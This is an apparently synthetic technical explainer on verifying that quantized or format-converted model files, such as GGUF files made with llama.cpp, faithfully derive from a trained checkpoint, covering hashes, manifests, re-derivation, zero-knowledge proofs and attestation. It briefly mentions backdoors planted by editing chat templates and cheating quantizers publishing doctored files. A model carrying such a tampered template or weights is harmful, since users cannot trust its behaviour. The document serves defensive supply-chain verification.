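# Proving quantization and format conversion between a trained checkpoint and a served model

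## The steps between a trained checkpoint and a served model

A trained large language model is a set of files that hold a few billion numbers, called weights, and the settings a program needs to compute with them. The *checkpoint* is the weights as the developer saved them, before any conversion. Most people who run a model on their own machine instead load a *served model*, a file that someone made from the checkpoint by changing its format, rounding the weights to a few bits each, and sometimes leaving some of them out. This rounding, called *quantization*, is the main reason a laptop can run a model with billions of weights.

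Findings from testing a checkpoint, or from proving how the developer trained it, may not apply to the served model. That depends on the conversion between the two, which is often done by a third party with no tie to the developer. The question is whether that party can show that the conversion was faithful, meaning that the served file is exactly what the stated conversion produces from that checkpoint. Faithfulness and good behaviour need separate evidence, because a faithful conversion can still damage a model badly, and a model can appear to work as before after a dishonest one.

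### One model, from checkpoint to server

One example is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model of roughly four billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team stores the checkpoint on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as two weight files of 5.33 and 3.99 GB, along with a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table that splits text into the units the model reads) and a chat template (the text pattern that marks who is speaking in a conversation). The weights are in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The team trained its earlier Qwen3 models in the same format, according to its quantization guide, *llama.cpp*.

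A firm called Muniment publishes a 4-bit version of this model, and its model card, munimentai's *Qwen3.5 4B GGUF*, gives every command the firm used. The first step changes the file format. A script from llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary hardware, reads the checkpoint and writes a single GGUF file. The specification by ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, requires this file to contain everything a program needs to load the model. It holds the weights, as named arrays called tensors, and metadata with the architecture, the tokenizer and usually the chat template. The checkpoint is in BF16 and Muniment chose BF16 for the output too, so this step mostly repackages the weights rather than rounding them.

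Some publishers then prune the model by removing some of its weights. The user guide for llama.cpp's *quantize* documents an option that deletes whole layers by number, such as layers 20, 21 and 22, in the same run that quantizes the rest. Muniment pruned nothing and states this on the card.

Another optional step gathers calibration data. The tool llama-imatrix runs the model over a text file and records statistics on which weights matter most for that text. The quantizer can use these statistics, called an *importance matrix* or imatrix, to keep the rounding error low in those weights. Qwen advises choosing text that resembles the intended use. Muniment skipped this step as well.

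Quantization takes one command with a preset name, here Q4_K_M. The program divides each tensor into small blocks, replaces each weight with a low-bit integer code, and stores a *block scale* with each block to multiply its codes by. In the simplest case, with a block scale of 0.03, a weight of 0.1 becomes the code 3, which decodes to 0.09. Choosing the scales and codes is a small optimization problem. The preset also mixes formats, giving some tensors more bits than others, so "4-bit" is approximate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp lists an average of 4.89 bits per weight under Q4_K_M and a reduction in file size from 14.96 GiB at 16 bits to 4.58 GiB. Muniment's file for Qwen3.5-4B is 2,783,446,784 bytes.

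In the last step, loading, the server maps the file into memory and reads the metadata. During each computation, it multiplies codes by scales to recover approximate weights. It also wraps each user's message in the chat template stored in the file, so the answers depend on the template as well as the weights.

### The claim to be proved

All of this fits into one line:

**Q = T(W, R, C, M; E)**

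The formula comes from *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), a study of quantized model files, with R replacing the paper's theta. T is the conversion procedure, and the other letters stand for its output and inputs.

- **Q** is the served file. In the example it is the 2.78 GB file that Muniment publishes.
- **W** is the source weights: Qwen's checkpoint at the revision whose identifier begins 851bf6e. Liu and Tsai draw the line one step later. Their W is the 16-bit GGUF that enters the quantizer, and they treat the change of file format as a separate stage. Either choice works, provided the claim names the exact file.
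- **R** is the recipe, the full list of quantization choices including the number format of every tensor. The name Q4_K_M is a shorthand for a recipe and can mislead. Liu and Tsai found a publisher whose Q4_K_M files for Qwen3.5 models kept certain tensors at 32 bits, which the stock preset of that name does not do. If the publisher pruned layers by number, that list belongs in R too.
- **C** is the calibration statistics. For Muniment's file C is empty. Where a publisher did use an importance matrix, C is itself the output of an earlier computation on W and some text, with an environment of its own, so a claim has to fix the matrix and not just name the text.
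- **M** is the metadata and other parts that are not weights, such as the chat template. Someone who edits the template can change how the model responds in every conversation without touching a single weight, and researchers have already built backdoors that way.
- **E** is the environment: the software release, compiler, build settings and processor on which the conversion ran.

E stands behind a semicolon because, ideally, it would not matter. In practice, the same inputs often give different files when E changes. munimentai reports that a rebuild from scratch reproduced the published file byte for byte, but also that two builds from the same source revisions gave different bytes when the versions of the converter's supporting packages were free to vary. The card fixes those versions and the llama.cpp revision, but it doesn't list the compiler or the processor, which can also matter. Liu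 and Tsai quantized a 16-bit file of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the same hash on both machines, to Q4_K_M using the same llama.cpp release on an Apple M4 and a Linux PC. With default build settings the two outputs differed, though each machine reproduced its own output exactly. If a claim leaves E unspecified, honest conversions can therefore produce more than one Q that fits it.

### Commitments, and why a signature falls short

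A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a set of weights, so that nobody can swap them later without detection. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hash of Muniment's file begins with 5ca0d868, and anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two. A developer can also publish the hash of weights that stay secret. Anyone who guesses those weights can test the guess against a plain hash, so cryptographers usually mix a secret random number into the commitment.

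Model publishers have begun to sign such hashes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Liu and Tsai name two schemes, Sigstore's model signing and the one in NVIDIA's model catalogue, that sign the hashes of the files a developer releases. A signature on W lets a user confirm that they have the developer's original weights. But the user wants to run Q, and the hash of Q has no visible relation to the hash of W, even if Q is a correct rounding of W. The signature on W therefore doesn't help the user tell whether Q has been doctored.

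Signing Q instead shows only that the holder of a certain key published this file. A *cheating quantizer*, a party that publishes something other than the honest result of the stated conversion, can also validly sign a doctored file. Even when the developer signs both files, the only evidence that one was converted from the other is the developer's word.

Liu and Tsai propose that the party that ran the conversion sign a manifest that commits to the hash of W and to R, C, M and E. Publishing the manifest makes the claim "this is a Q4_K_M of that model" precise enough to test, but it does not prove the claim or show that the inputs were sound. If the quantizer supplied a strange importance matrix, the manifest only identifies which one it was.

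### Three kinds of evidence

**Public re-derivation** means running the conversion again from the disclosed inputs and comparing hashes. Software distributors already do this with compiled programs. Liu and Tsai report that independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of Linux. A verifier who re-derives a file needs to trust very little beyond their own computer and the hash function. Users who don't want to run the conversion can rely on independent rebuilders who post their results in a public log that nobody can quietly edit, but they must trust that at least one rebuilder did the work honestly. (Muniment did its matching rebuild itself, which is a good sign that the instructions work but not yet independent evidence for an outsider.) The method is demanding because the verifier must have W and honest runs must agree to the last bit,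 since otherwise a mismatch may have an innocent cause. The share of published files that meet both requirements has to be measured.

**A zero-knowledge proof** lets a verifier check the conversion without seeing W. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), by Peng, Zhao and colleagues, describes the general scheme. A prover wants to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is written as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications that takes a public input x and a secret input w and gives zero exactly when the statement holds. A setup procedure uses the circuit to produce one key for proving and one for verifying. The prover makes a proof from x, w and the proving key, and the verifier checks it using only x and the verifying key. For quantization, x would contain the recipe and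 the commitments to W and Q, while w would contain the weights themselves. Proving usually takes far more computation than checking because the prover has to carry every arithmetic step of the conversion through the circuit. The verifier still has to trust the cryptographic assumptions, the honesty of the setup in some systems, and that the circuit correctly encodes the conversion.

Peng and colleagues sort the field into proofs of training, testing and inference (the computing of answers), with no separate category for conversion. A proof of training ends with a commitment to W, and a proof of inference begins with a commitment to the model the server runs. If that model is a quantized Q, the two commitments are to different models, and linking them requires a proof of the conversion step T.

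**Hardware attestation** relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The quantizer runs inside it, and the signed statement ties the hashes of W and Q together. This adds little computing time and works even if nobody else can repeat the run bit for bit. However, the verifier has to trust that the manufacturer's isolation holds and that nobody has extracted the signing keys. As Liu and Tsai point out, the verifier also needs some other reason to accept the quantizer program, because the attestation shows that an approved program ran, not that its algorithm is correct. The attestation must be made during the conversion, so nobody can add one later for a run that took place on an ordinary machine.

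For open weights, re-derivation is the natural choice because anyone can get W, the computation is modest next to training, and it needs no special hardware or cryptography. Attestation is a fallback for pipelines that don't repeat exactly, which may include those that quantize on graphics processors. If the weights are secret, the public can't re-derive Q, which leaves a zero-knowledge proof, whose main drawback is heavy computation, or attestation, whose main drawback is having to trust a chip maker. Neither makes much sense unless Q is also secret, because a published 4-bit file reveals every weight to within a rounding step. The realistic case is a company that keeps both files secret, serves users over the internet, and publishes only commitments.

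### Three ways to store 0.1

How hard a conversion is to repeat or prove depends a good deal on how computers store numbers. The number 0.1 is a convenient test because it can't be written exactly in a finite number of binary digits.

*Floating-point* formats store a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much like scientific notation. BF16 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. 0.1 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, and the nearest value to 1.6 that 7 fraction bits allow is 205/128, so BF16 stores 0.1 as 0.10009765625. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, from 1/2048 near 0.1 to 2 near 300. The processor rounds after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A compiler that reorders or merges operations can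 therefore change a result, which is how the bytes of Q come to depend on the environment E. FP16 and FP32 work the same way but divide their bits differently.

*Fixed-point* numbers are integers with a shared scaling factor. With 16 fractional bits, the factor is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and 0.1 becomes the integer 6554, which stands for 6554/65536, or about 0.100006. The gap between neighboring values is about 0.000015 everywhere. That is finer than BF16 near 0.1 but much coarser near zero, where a weight of 0.000005 rounds to 0. Additions are exact in any order as long as the integers don't overflow. Products have to be rescaled and rounded. For example, 6554 × 6554 = 42,954,916, which divided by 65,536 rounds to 655, or about 0.00999. Converting 0.1 to BF16 first also changes the result. The BF16 value converts exactly to the integer 6560, whereas converting 0.1 directly gives 6554.

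Most zero-knowledge proofs compute with numbers in a *finite field*, which is the set of integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p as a clock does at twelve. Division is possible, but the result doesn't approximate the ordinary quotient. With p = 97, one tenth is 68, because 10 × 68 = 680 leaves remainder 1 on division by 97. Provers therefore represent one tenth by the fixed-point integer 6554 in a much larger field and keep track of the scaling factor themselves. Additions and multiplications then add very little work to the proof, but rounding is harder because a field has no built-in ordering of its elements. To prove the product above, the prover supplies the result 655 and the remainder 28,836, and the circuit checks that 655 × 65,536 + 28,836 = 42,954,916. The circuit must also perform a *range check* to confirm that the remainder is small enough,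 or a dishonest prover could supply any result and solve for a remainder to match. Floating-point arithmetic needs range checks too, as well as a shift whose length depends on hidden exponents, which is one reason why proofs of training mostly use fixed-point numbers.

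## Format conversion without quantization

Rewriting the checkpoint as a GGUF file is the first step toward a served model and the easiest to prove. Most of the conversion only moves numbers. The exceptions are some rounding, some settings that the converter derives, and a little arithmetic for a few architectures.

### What the converter does to a Llama model

A checkpoint on Hugging Face usually stores its weights in safetensors files, which are plain containers for named tensors. Its settings are in `config.json`. The mid-2024 version of llama.cpp's main conversion script, `convert-hf-to-gguf.py`, covered many architectures. Debian distributes an older script from the same project that handles only Meta's Llama models and close relatives. Llama is a good example because many other developers copied its layout.

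The converter renames each tensor. For example, the query matrix of the first layer, `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`, becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight`. The new names come from a fixed table, and the main script stops with an error if a tensor has no entry there. The converter also drops a few tensors that the serving program doesn't need, such as a stored list of rotation frequencies. According to llama.cpp's guide to adding a model, a tensor's dimensions are usually listed in the reverse of their order in PyTorch, the library that most developers train with. This changes how the shape is written but leaves the numbers in the same sequence.

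The converter reorders the rows of two matrices in each layer, the query and key matrices. Llama encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key vectors, which is called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The rows of each matrix are grouped into blocks called heads. Hugging Face's layout pairs each row in the first half of a head with the matching row in the second half, whereas llama.cpp puts the two rows next to each other, so the converter interleaves the halves. In a head with rows 0 to 7, the new order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7.

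The row order after conversion depends on how the code counts heads. For a key matrix of 1,024 rows in a model with 32 query heads and 8 key heads, the Llama script reorders the rows in eight groups of 128. The main script's routine for the Baichuan and Xverse model families would use four groups of 256 and produce a different order. The two rules agree whenever a model has equal numbers of query and key heads, but a claim should still specify the exact code used.

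Other architectures need more rearranging. Baichuan stores its query, key and value matrices stacked as a single matrix, which the script splits into thirds. Bloom groups the rows of its combined matrix by head, and the script reorders them so that all the query rows come first. If a Bloom checkpoint has no separate output matrix, the script writes the embedding matrix twice, under two names. For models with several expert networks per layer, the Llama script stacks the experts' matrices into a single tensor.

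Converting a few architectures requires arithmetic on the weights. Google's Gemma stores each normalization weight as its difference from 1, and llama.cpp's converter adds the 1 back. In FP32 this is exact unless the stored weight is smaller than about 0.000015. For Mamba, a design without attention, the converter replaces a stored logarithm with the negative of its exponential. Math libraries can differ in the last bit of an exponential, so the environment E can affect the result even before quantization.

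The script always writes one-dimensional tensors and normalization weights as FP32, and it writes the large matrices in the format the user picks. If the user doesn't pick one, the script chooses one based on the first tensor. It ignores the type stated in `config.json` because, according to a developer's comment, "some finetunes lie".

### Proving copies and permutations

If the weights are public, anyone can check all of this by running the script. If they are secret, the copies and permutations need only a proof that committed entries are equal. The rearrangement depends on the architecture, not the weights, so it can be public, and the verifier then knows which input entry each output entry should equal.

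A prover can show all these equalities at once with a random number. Suppose a head has four rows with one entry each, 5, 7, 2 and 9, and arithmetic is modulo 97. The correct permutation gives 5, 2, 7, 9. After the prover has committed to both lists, the verifier picks a random number, say 10, and asks for the sum of the output entries weighted by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. That is 5 + 20 + 700 + 9,000 = 9,725, or 25 modulo 97. The input entries must give the same total when weighted by 1, 100, 10 and 1,000, which are the same powers of 10 reordered to match the permutation. A prover who skipped the permutation and committed to 5, 7, 2, 9 as the output would get 9,275, or 60 modulo 97, and fail the check.

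Two different lists of n entries agree on this sum for at most n − 1 choices of the random number, so in a field with at least 2²⁵⁰ elements, a false list of four billion entries passes with probability below 2⁻²¹⁸. The commitment must support sums over hidden entries, as polynomial commitments do. A prover who starts from a plain SHA-256 hash, which lacks this support, must also compute the hash inside the circuit, which adds considerable computation.

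The proof has to cover the position of each number as well as its value, since a model with scrambled rows would pass a check that ignored order. The public map also has to list the tensors that the converter drops or writes twice.

### Proving casts

BF16 and FP32 both have an 8-bit exponent, but FP32 has 16 more fraction bits. The Llama script converts BF16 to FP32 by shifting the bits 16 places to the left. The BF16 pattern for 0.1, 3DCD in hexadecimal, becomes 3DCD0000, and the value stays the same. Read as an integer, the output pattern is 65,536 times the input pattern, so a proof can use the random-sum check here too, with that extra factor.

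FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, so it is more precise than BF16 but has a much narrower range. Its largest finite value is 65,504. Below about 0.00006, its values are evenly spaced 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) apart.

| BF16 value in the checkpoint | After a cast to FP32 | After a cast to FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10009765625 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 70,144 | unchanged | infinity |
| 0.000000998 | unchanged | 0.000001013 |
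| 0.00000002 | unchanged | 0 |

Every BF16 value with a magnitude between 2⁻¹⁷ (about 0.0000076) and 65,280 converts to FP16 exactly, and this range covers nearly all the weights of a typical language model. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 3 in 10,000 fall below the lower bound. In a model with four billion weights, that is more than a million, though none of them changes by more than 0.00000003. The effect on the model's output is usually negligible, but the exact checkpoint can't be recovered from the FP16 file. Weights above the upper bound are rare but far more serious, because they become infinite in FP16 and can ruin the model's output.

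A proof of the cast from BF16 to FP16 must specify which neighbouring value to round to, how to break ties, and how to handle values above 65,504, the largest finite FP16 value. BF16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so the rule fits in a public table with one row per pattern. The prover then shows that every pair of input and output appears in the table. For an FP32 checkpoint, the table would need over four billion rows, so the prover has to prove the rounding itself, as with quantization.

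### Metadata and the chat template

The converter copies some settings and works out others. The mid-2024 main script records the checkpoint folder's name as the model's name, so two people who convert the same checkpoint from differently named folders get files with different hashes. Meta's original Llama files don't state how much text the model can handle, so when the Llama script reads them, it infers the limit from other settings, a method the developers call a hack in a code comment. For an ordinary Llama model, for example, the script writes 4,096 tokens if a certain normalization constant is 0.00001.

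Sometimes the publisher also edits the input. IBM's *gguf*, the conversion pipeline for its Granite models, changes an architecture name in `config.json` before converting some vision models, because newer versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library write the wrong name for conversion. A verifier who started from the unedited file would not repeat IBM's conversion.

A tokenizer cuts text into rough pieces before it looks up tokens, and the rules for cutting differ between models. To identify a model's rules, the main script encodes a fixed test string containing odd spacing, emoji and several alphabets, hashes the resulting list of tokens, and looks up the hash in a table. The script won't convert a model whose hash isn't in the table.

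This metadata is usually not secret, even when the weights are, so a proof can leave it out of the circuit and include a hash of the finished bytes. The hash fixes which chat template and tokenizer the served model uses. A reader can check whether the template is the developer's own by comparing the two texts. It makes sense to publish separate hashes for the tensors and the metadata, so that a difference in the model's recorded name doesn't look like a difference in its weights.

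Liu and Tsai tested one such conversion, running Qwen's checkpoint of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through the converter release that the publisher of a GGUF version had named. Both runs reproduced the published FP16 file bit for bit, on a different machine from the publisher's. A much newer release of the converter gave the same tensors but different metadata. This is a single repository, but there is good reason to expect similar results elsewhere. A cast rounds each number separately, by a rule set in the floating-point standard, so a compiler has no order of operations to change. The quantized file from the same repository did not reproduce.

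### Merging an adapter is arithmetic

Many served models combine a base checkpoint with a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, a small set of extra weights that someone trained to change the model's behaviour. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. Together they have 131,072 entries, against almost 16.8 million in W. Merging means computing

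**W′ = W + s · B · A**

and saving W′ in place of W, where s is a scaling factor. The new file has the same tensor names and shapes as the old one, so the step can pass for a change of format. But each entry of W′ involves 16 products, a sum and usually a rounding, and no permutation or cast turns W into W′.

The rounding matters because adapters often make small changes. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0005 apart. If the base weight is 0.10009765625 and the adapter adds 0.0002, the merged weight rounds back to its original value. If the adapter adds 0.0003, the weight rounds up to 0.1005859375, a change of almost 0.0005. A merged model therefore differs slightly from the base model with the adapter running beside it.

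A proof of merging needs commitments to the base weights and the adapter. It also has to fix the value of s, which matrices the adapter changes, the number format and order of the sums, and the final rounding. If the publisher merges two adapters and rounds after each one, the proof must also fix the order of the merges. A claim that names only the base checkpoint as W is false for a merged model, even if the publisher merged the weights honestly.

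Publishers can avoid the problem by not merging the adapter into the base model. The GGUF specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, allows files that contain only an adapter. The publisher can then commit to the base and the adapter separately, and the server applies the adapter during inference.

### When the converter itself is wrong

A conversion can be repeatable and still wrong. llama.cpp's converter had such a bug in the code that handles checkpoints already stored in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from Nvidia. According to llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, this code skipped the reordering of query and key rows, and the converted models produced gibberish. TinyLlama-1.1B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 4,419 before the fix and 43.9 after it, compared with 44.0 for a version that went through BF16. Anyone who re-derived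 the faulty file with the same code should have got a matching hash, and a zero-knowledge proof of that code would also have been valid.

Faults like this also make "converted with llama.cpp" too vague a claim. InstructLab's *Optional: Converting a Model to GGUF and Quantizing* tells users to fix a bug by editing the script by hand so that it writes the embedding matrix a second time as the output matrix. Two people who name the same release can therefore produce different files if only one of them applied the patch.

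The largest test of published files found less evidence of bad conversions than its first version had suggested. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 327 GGUF files, 305 from the official library of Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp, and 22 from Hugging Face. Patodiya ran each file on 15 short Python tasks, then retested suspect files on the full set of 164. Seven of the Ollama files (2.3%) solved at most six of the 164 tasks, and all seven were low-bit versions of models with four billion parameters or fewer.

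The first version of the study compared the suspect files with another publisher's files, which used an importance matrix, and concluded that the conversions were defective. Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven suspect files from the original weights without an importance matrix, and every tensor matched. These five files were correctly produced by a recipe that doesn't work for those models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an importance matrix raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing quantization levels.

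The study did find one clear fault in metadata. Two Hugging Face files of deepseek-coder-6.7B had no chat template, so Ollama used a generic one, and nearly all the answers continued into invented conversation turns. With the right template and the same weights, the two files' scores rose from 16 and 18 out of 164 to 98 and 101.

Twenty-six of the Ollama files also don't record the rules for splitting text into pieces. Twelve of these are versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, and all twelve did badly, even at 16 bits. But the other fourteen work, so Patodiya does not settle on a cause.

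Patodiya cites a study of converters to ONNX, a format for exchanging neural networks between programs. In a third of the failures reported in that study, the model converted but computed the wrong thing. We can't tell from this how often conversions fail, because it is a share of reported failures rather than of all conversions. Patodiya also cites another study, which found that converted models generally kept the accuracy of the originals.

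Rebuilding a file with llama.cpp can't reveal an error that llama.cpp makes every time. To find one, someone has to run the original model in its own software and compare its outputs with those of the converted model. llama.cpp's instructions for converting new models include such a check on the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. According to the same instructions, models already supported can show small numerical differences that don't harm the text, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and a subtle error could fall within it.

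## How quantization methods choose the stored numbers

Converting between file formats mostly moves numbers, whereas a quantizer chooses new scales and codes. Quantization methods choose these differently, and for some methods the result depends on much more than the weights.

### Round-to-nearest

The simplest method sets the scale from the largest weight in a block and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that scale. For signed 4-bit codes from −7 to 7, the rule is

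**s = max|w| / 7,  q = round(w / s)**

and the server later computes s × q. Take the block 0.21, −0.70, 0.33, 0.05. The largest magnitude is 0.70, so s = 0.1, and dividing by s gives 2.1, −7, 3.3 and 0.5. The first three codes are 2, −7 and 3. The last weight lies exactly halfway between two codes. A program that rounds ties away from zero stores 1, and a program that rounds ties to the nearest even number stores 0. Both codes are wrong by 0.05, so neither is more accurate, but the two files have different hashes.

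The number format of the input can also break the tie. When these weights are stored in FP32, the quotient is exactly 0.5. In BF16, 0.70 becomes 0.69921875 and 0.05 becomes about 0.050049, so the quotient is 0.501 and the code is 1 under either rule. In FP16, the quotient is 0.4997 and the code is 0. Two people who convert the same FP32 checkpoint to different 16-bit formats before quantizing can therefore get different 4-bit codes.

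Round-to-nearest uses no calibration data and no search. Its output depends on W and on a recipe that fixes the block size, the divisor, the tie rule and the precision of the division. The recipe must also specify whether the program divides by s or multiplies by 1/s, as many programs do, because this can change the last bit of the quotient. Once the recipe covers all this, the environment has little effect on the output, because a maximum is the same whatever order the values are compared in, and the floating-point standard fixes the result of a single division or multiplication.

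### Q8_0

Q8_0 is llama.cpp's 8-bit version of round-to-nearest, with blocks of 32 weights and a divisor of 127. According to the source code of release b3179 (mid-2024), llama.cpp computes each block's scale in FP32 and stores it in FP16, but computes the codes from the unrounded FP32 scale. If the largest magnitude in a block is 0.70, the scale is about 0.0055118 and the stored value is about 0.0055122. The weight −0.70 gets the code −127, which decodes to −0.70005. A program that rounded the scale before computing the codes would fit the same verbal description but could store a different code for a weight near a tie. Each block takes 32 bytes for codes and 2 bytes for the scale, or 8.5 bits per weight.

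The plain version of the function rounds ties away from zero. The same source file has faster versions for particular processors that round differently. The versions for Arm chips and for x86 chips with AVX instructions round ties to the even neighbour, while the WebAssembly version drops the fraction. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 127/128, so that the scale is exactly 1/128, and another weight is 2.5/128. The plain version stores 3 and the others store 2. For a weight of 2.9/128, the WebAssembly version still stores 2, while the others store 3.

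The developers keep these versions separate. In a comment, they label the plain one a "reference implementation for deterministic creation of model files", while the fast ones are for rounding intermediate values as a model runs. Anyone writing an independent checker, or a circuit for a proof, has to copy the version that produced the numbers being checked.

### Q4_K and the search for a scale

Q4_K is the main format in Muniment's 4-bit file. It divides each row of a matrix into superblocks of 256 weights, and each superblock into eight blocks of 32. Every block has a scale s and a minimum m, and a code q between 0 and 15 decodes to s × q − m. Subtracting m shifts the sixteen levels to fit a block whose weights aren't centered on zero. If the four weights above were a whole block, their range would run from −0.70 to 0.33. The first guess would then be m = 0.70 and s = 1.03/15 ≈ 0.0687, with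 codes 13, 0, 15 and 11.

Other methods of this kind might stop there. Q4_K treats the guess as a starting point and searches for a scale and minimum with a lower weighted error:

**error = Σ hᵢ (s·qᵢ − m − wᵢ)²**

where hᵢ says how much an error in weight i matters. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote out the search as an algorithm, to their knowledge the first time anyone had done so outside the source code. Without calibration data, it goes as follows.

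1. The program sets hᵢ = r + |wᵢ|, where r is the root mean square of the block's 32 weights. Large weights therefore count for more.
2. It tries 21 step sizes, from the block's range divided by 14 to the range divided by 16, and rounds the weights to codes with each one.
3. For each set of codes, it computes the scale and minimum that give the lowest error. With all sums running over the block, the best scale is s = (Σh·Σhqw − Σhw·Σhq) / (Σh·Σhq² − (Σhq)²), and a similar formula gives m. If m comes out negative, the program sets it to 0 and recomputes s. It keeps whichever attempt has the lowest error.
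4. It compresses the eight scales. The largest one divided by 63 becomes a shared unit, stored in FP16, and each block's scale becomes a 6-bit multiple of that unit. If the largest scale is 0.0126, the unit is 0.0002, and a block with a scale of 0.00713 gets the multiple 36, for an effective scale of about 0.0072. The eight minimums get the same treatment with their own unit.
5. It discards the codes from the search and rounds all 256 weights again with the compressed scales and minimums.

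A superblock needs 1,024 bits for codes, 96 for the 6-bit scales and minimums, and 32 for the two FP16 units. That is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

For Q4_K, the program rounds a number by adding 12,582,912 and reading the low bits of the result. Neighbouring FP32 values of that size are exactly 1 apart, so the addition rounds to the nearest integer, with ties going to the even one. Q4_K therefore rounds 0.5 to 0, while Q8_0 in the same release of the program rounds it to 1.

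The search makes Q4_K sensitive to the environment. Many processors can compute a × b + c in a single instruction that rounds once, at the end, instead of using two instructions that each round. Compilers may merge the two steps automatically, which is called floating-point contraction. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.61 leaves 0. The merged instruction keeps 5.6088 until the subtraction and gives −0.0012. The formula for s contains many expressions of this kind. If two step sizes have almost the same error, a difference in the last digit can change which one the search selects, and with it the block's scale and some of its weights' codes. Liu and Tsai trace the differences they measured between default builds to this effect.

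Simplifying the algebra is risky for the same reason. Once s is known, m also equals (s·Σhq − Σhw)/Σh in exact arithmetic. This is shorter than the expression in the code, but a checker that used it could still produce some values that differ from those in the published file.

Such a difference affects only the superblock it occurs in. A change in one block's scale may change the shared unit, and so the codes of all 256 weights in that superblock. The number of processor threads doesn't affect the codes, because each thread handles its own rows.

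Within a superblock, however, the weights depend on each other a good deal. With simple rounding, one can calculate exactly how far a weight can move before its code changes, as long as the largest weight doesn't change. Egashira and colleagues found this infeasible for Q4_K and related formats because every weight in a block helps determine the scale.

### The importance matrix

The importance matrix replaces the guess that large weights matter most with a measurement. A row of a weight matrix multiplies an input vector a, so rounding errors in the row change its output by the sum of (ŵⱼ − wⱼ)·aⱼ, where ŵⱼ is the decoded weight. Squaring this, averaging over a calibration text and ignoring correlations between inputs gives

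**Σ cⱼ (ŵⱼ − wⱼ)²,  with cⱼ = the average of aⱼ²**

The importance matrix holds these averages, one for each column of a weight matrix, and every row of the matrix shares them.

The four-weight block shows the effect if the codes stay at 2, −7, 3 and 0 and a single scale is fitted with s = Σcqw / Σcq². With equal importance, s is 0.1018 and the third weight, 0.33, decodes to 0.305. If the third column matters ten times as much as the others, s rises to 0.1064 and the third weight decodes to 0.319, but the second weight, −0.70, becomes less accurate and decodes to −0.745.

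In llama.cpp, supplying a matrix changes the search as well as the weighting. The importance of a weight becomes cⱼ·√(σ² + wⱼ²), where σ² is twice the mean square of the superblock's weights. The search tries 37 step sizes instead of 21, over a slightly narrower range, and a second search chooses the 6-bit scales. A matrix filled with ones would therefore not reproduce an uncalibrated file, so it and "no matrix" are different values of C. Egashira and colleagues classify Q4_K and its relatives as independent of calibration data, which is right only when the publisher supplies no matrix.

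The importance matrix (imatrix) can also affect which format a tensor gets. Debian ships a copy of llama.cpp's quantization program, *llama-quant.cpp*, with a speech-recognition package. Under the Q4_0 preset, if an imatrix is present, the program switches one weight tensor per layer to Q4_1 in the first eighth of the layers. A developer's comment describes this as a guard against "craziness" in those layers. If the imatrix has no entry for a tensor, the program prints a message and quantizes that tensor without calibration, so a file "made with an imatrix" may be only partly calibrated.

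It isn't easy to predict which models need a matrix. The uncalibrated recipe that broke Qwen2.5-Coder-3B left its 1.5B sibling working, Patodiya reports.

### What a preset name stands for

Q4_K is a format for one tensor, whereas the preset Q4_K_M assigns a format to each tensor in the model. In the version that Debian distributes, the preset uses Q4_K by default and gives extra bits to tensors where errors do more harm.

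In an ordinary Llama-style model, the output matrix uses Q6_K, a format with 6-bit codes that takes 6.5625 bits per weight. The attention value matrix and the feed-forward "down" matrix also use Q6_K in the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth, and every third layer in between, which is 16 layers in a 32-layer model. Normalization weights and a list of small tensors stay unquantized. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 19% of the weights use Q6_K, so the average is 0.81 × 4.5 + 0.19 × 6.5625 = 4.89 bits per weight, which matches the figure llama.cpp lists.

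Other architectures trigger other rules under the same name:

- If a model has no separate output matrix, the embedding matrix takes its place and gets Q6_K.
- In models with eight experts per layer, the attention key and value matrices get Q8_0.
- In a 70B model, the value matrices that would have been Q4_K become Q5_K.
- A combined query, key and value matrix gets Q5_K.
- If the length of a tensor's rows isn't a multiple of 256, Q4_K can't store it, and the program falls back to the older Q5_0 format, or to FP16 if that doesn't fit either.

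Users can override these assignments with text patterns that match tensor names. If several patterns match, the last one applies. Users can also turn off the mixing of formats. The program can start from a file that is already quantized, which it decodes to FP32 before rounding again. The preset name alone doesn't identify the assignment a publisher used, because that also depends on the program's release and any command-line overrides. However, the finished file records each tensor's format, so a verifier can read the assignment there.

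### GPTQ

GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the correlations that the importance matrix ignores. It rounds a row's weights one at a time, and after each one it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error.

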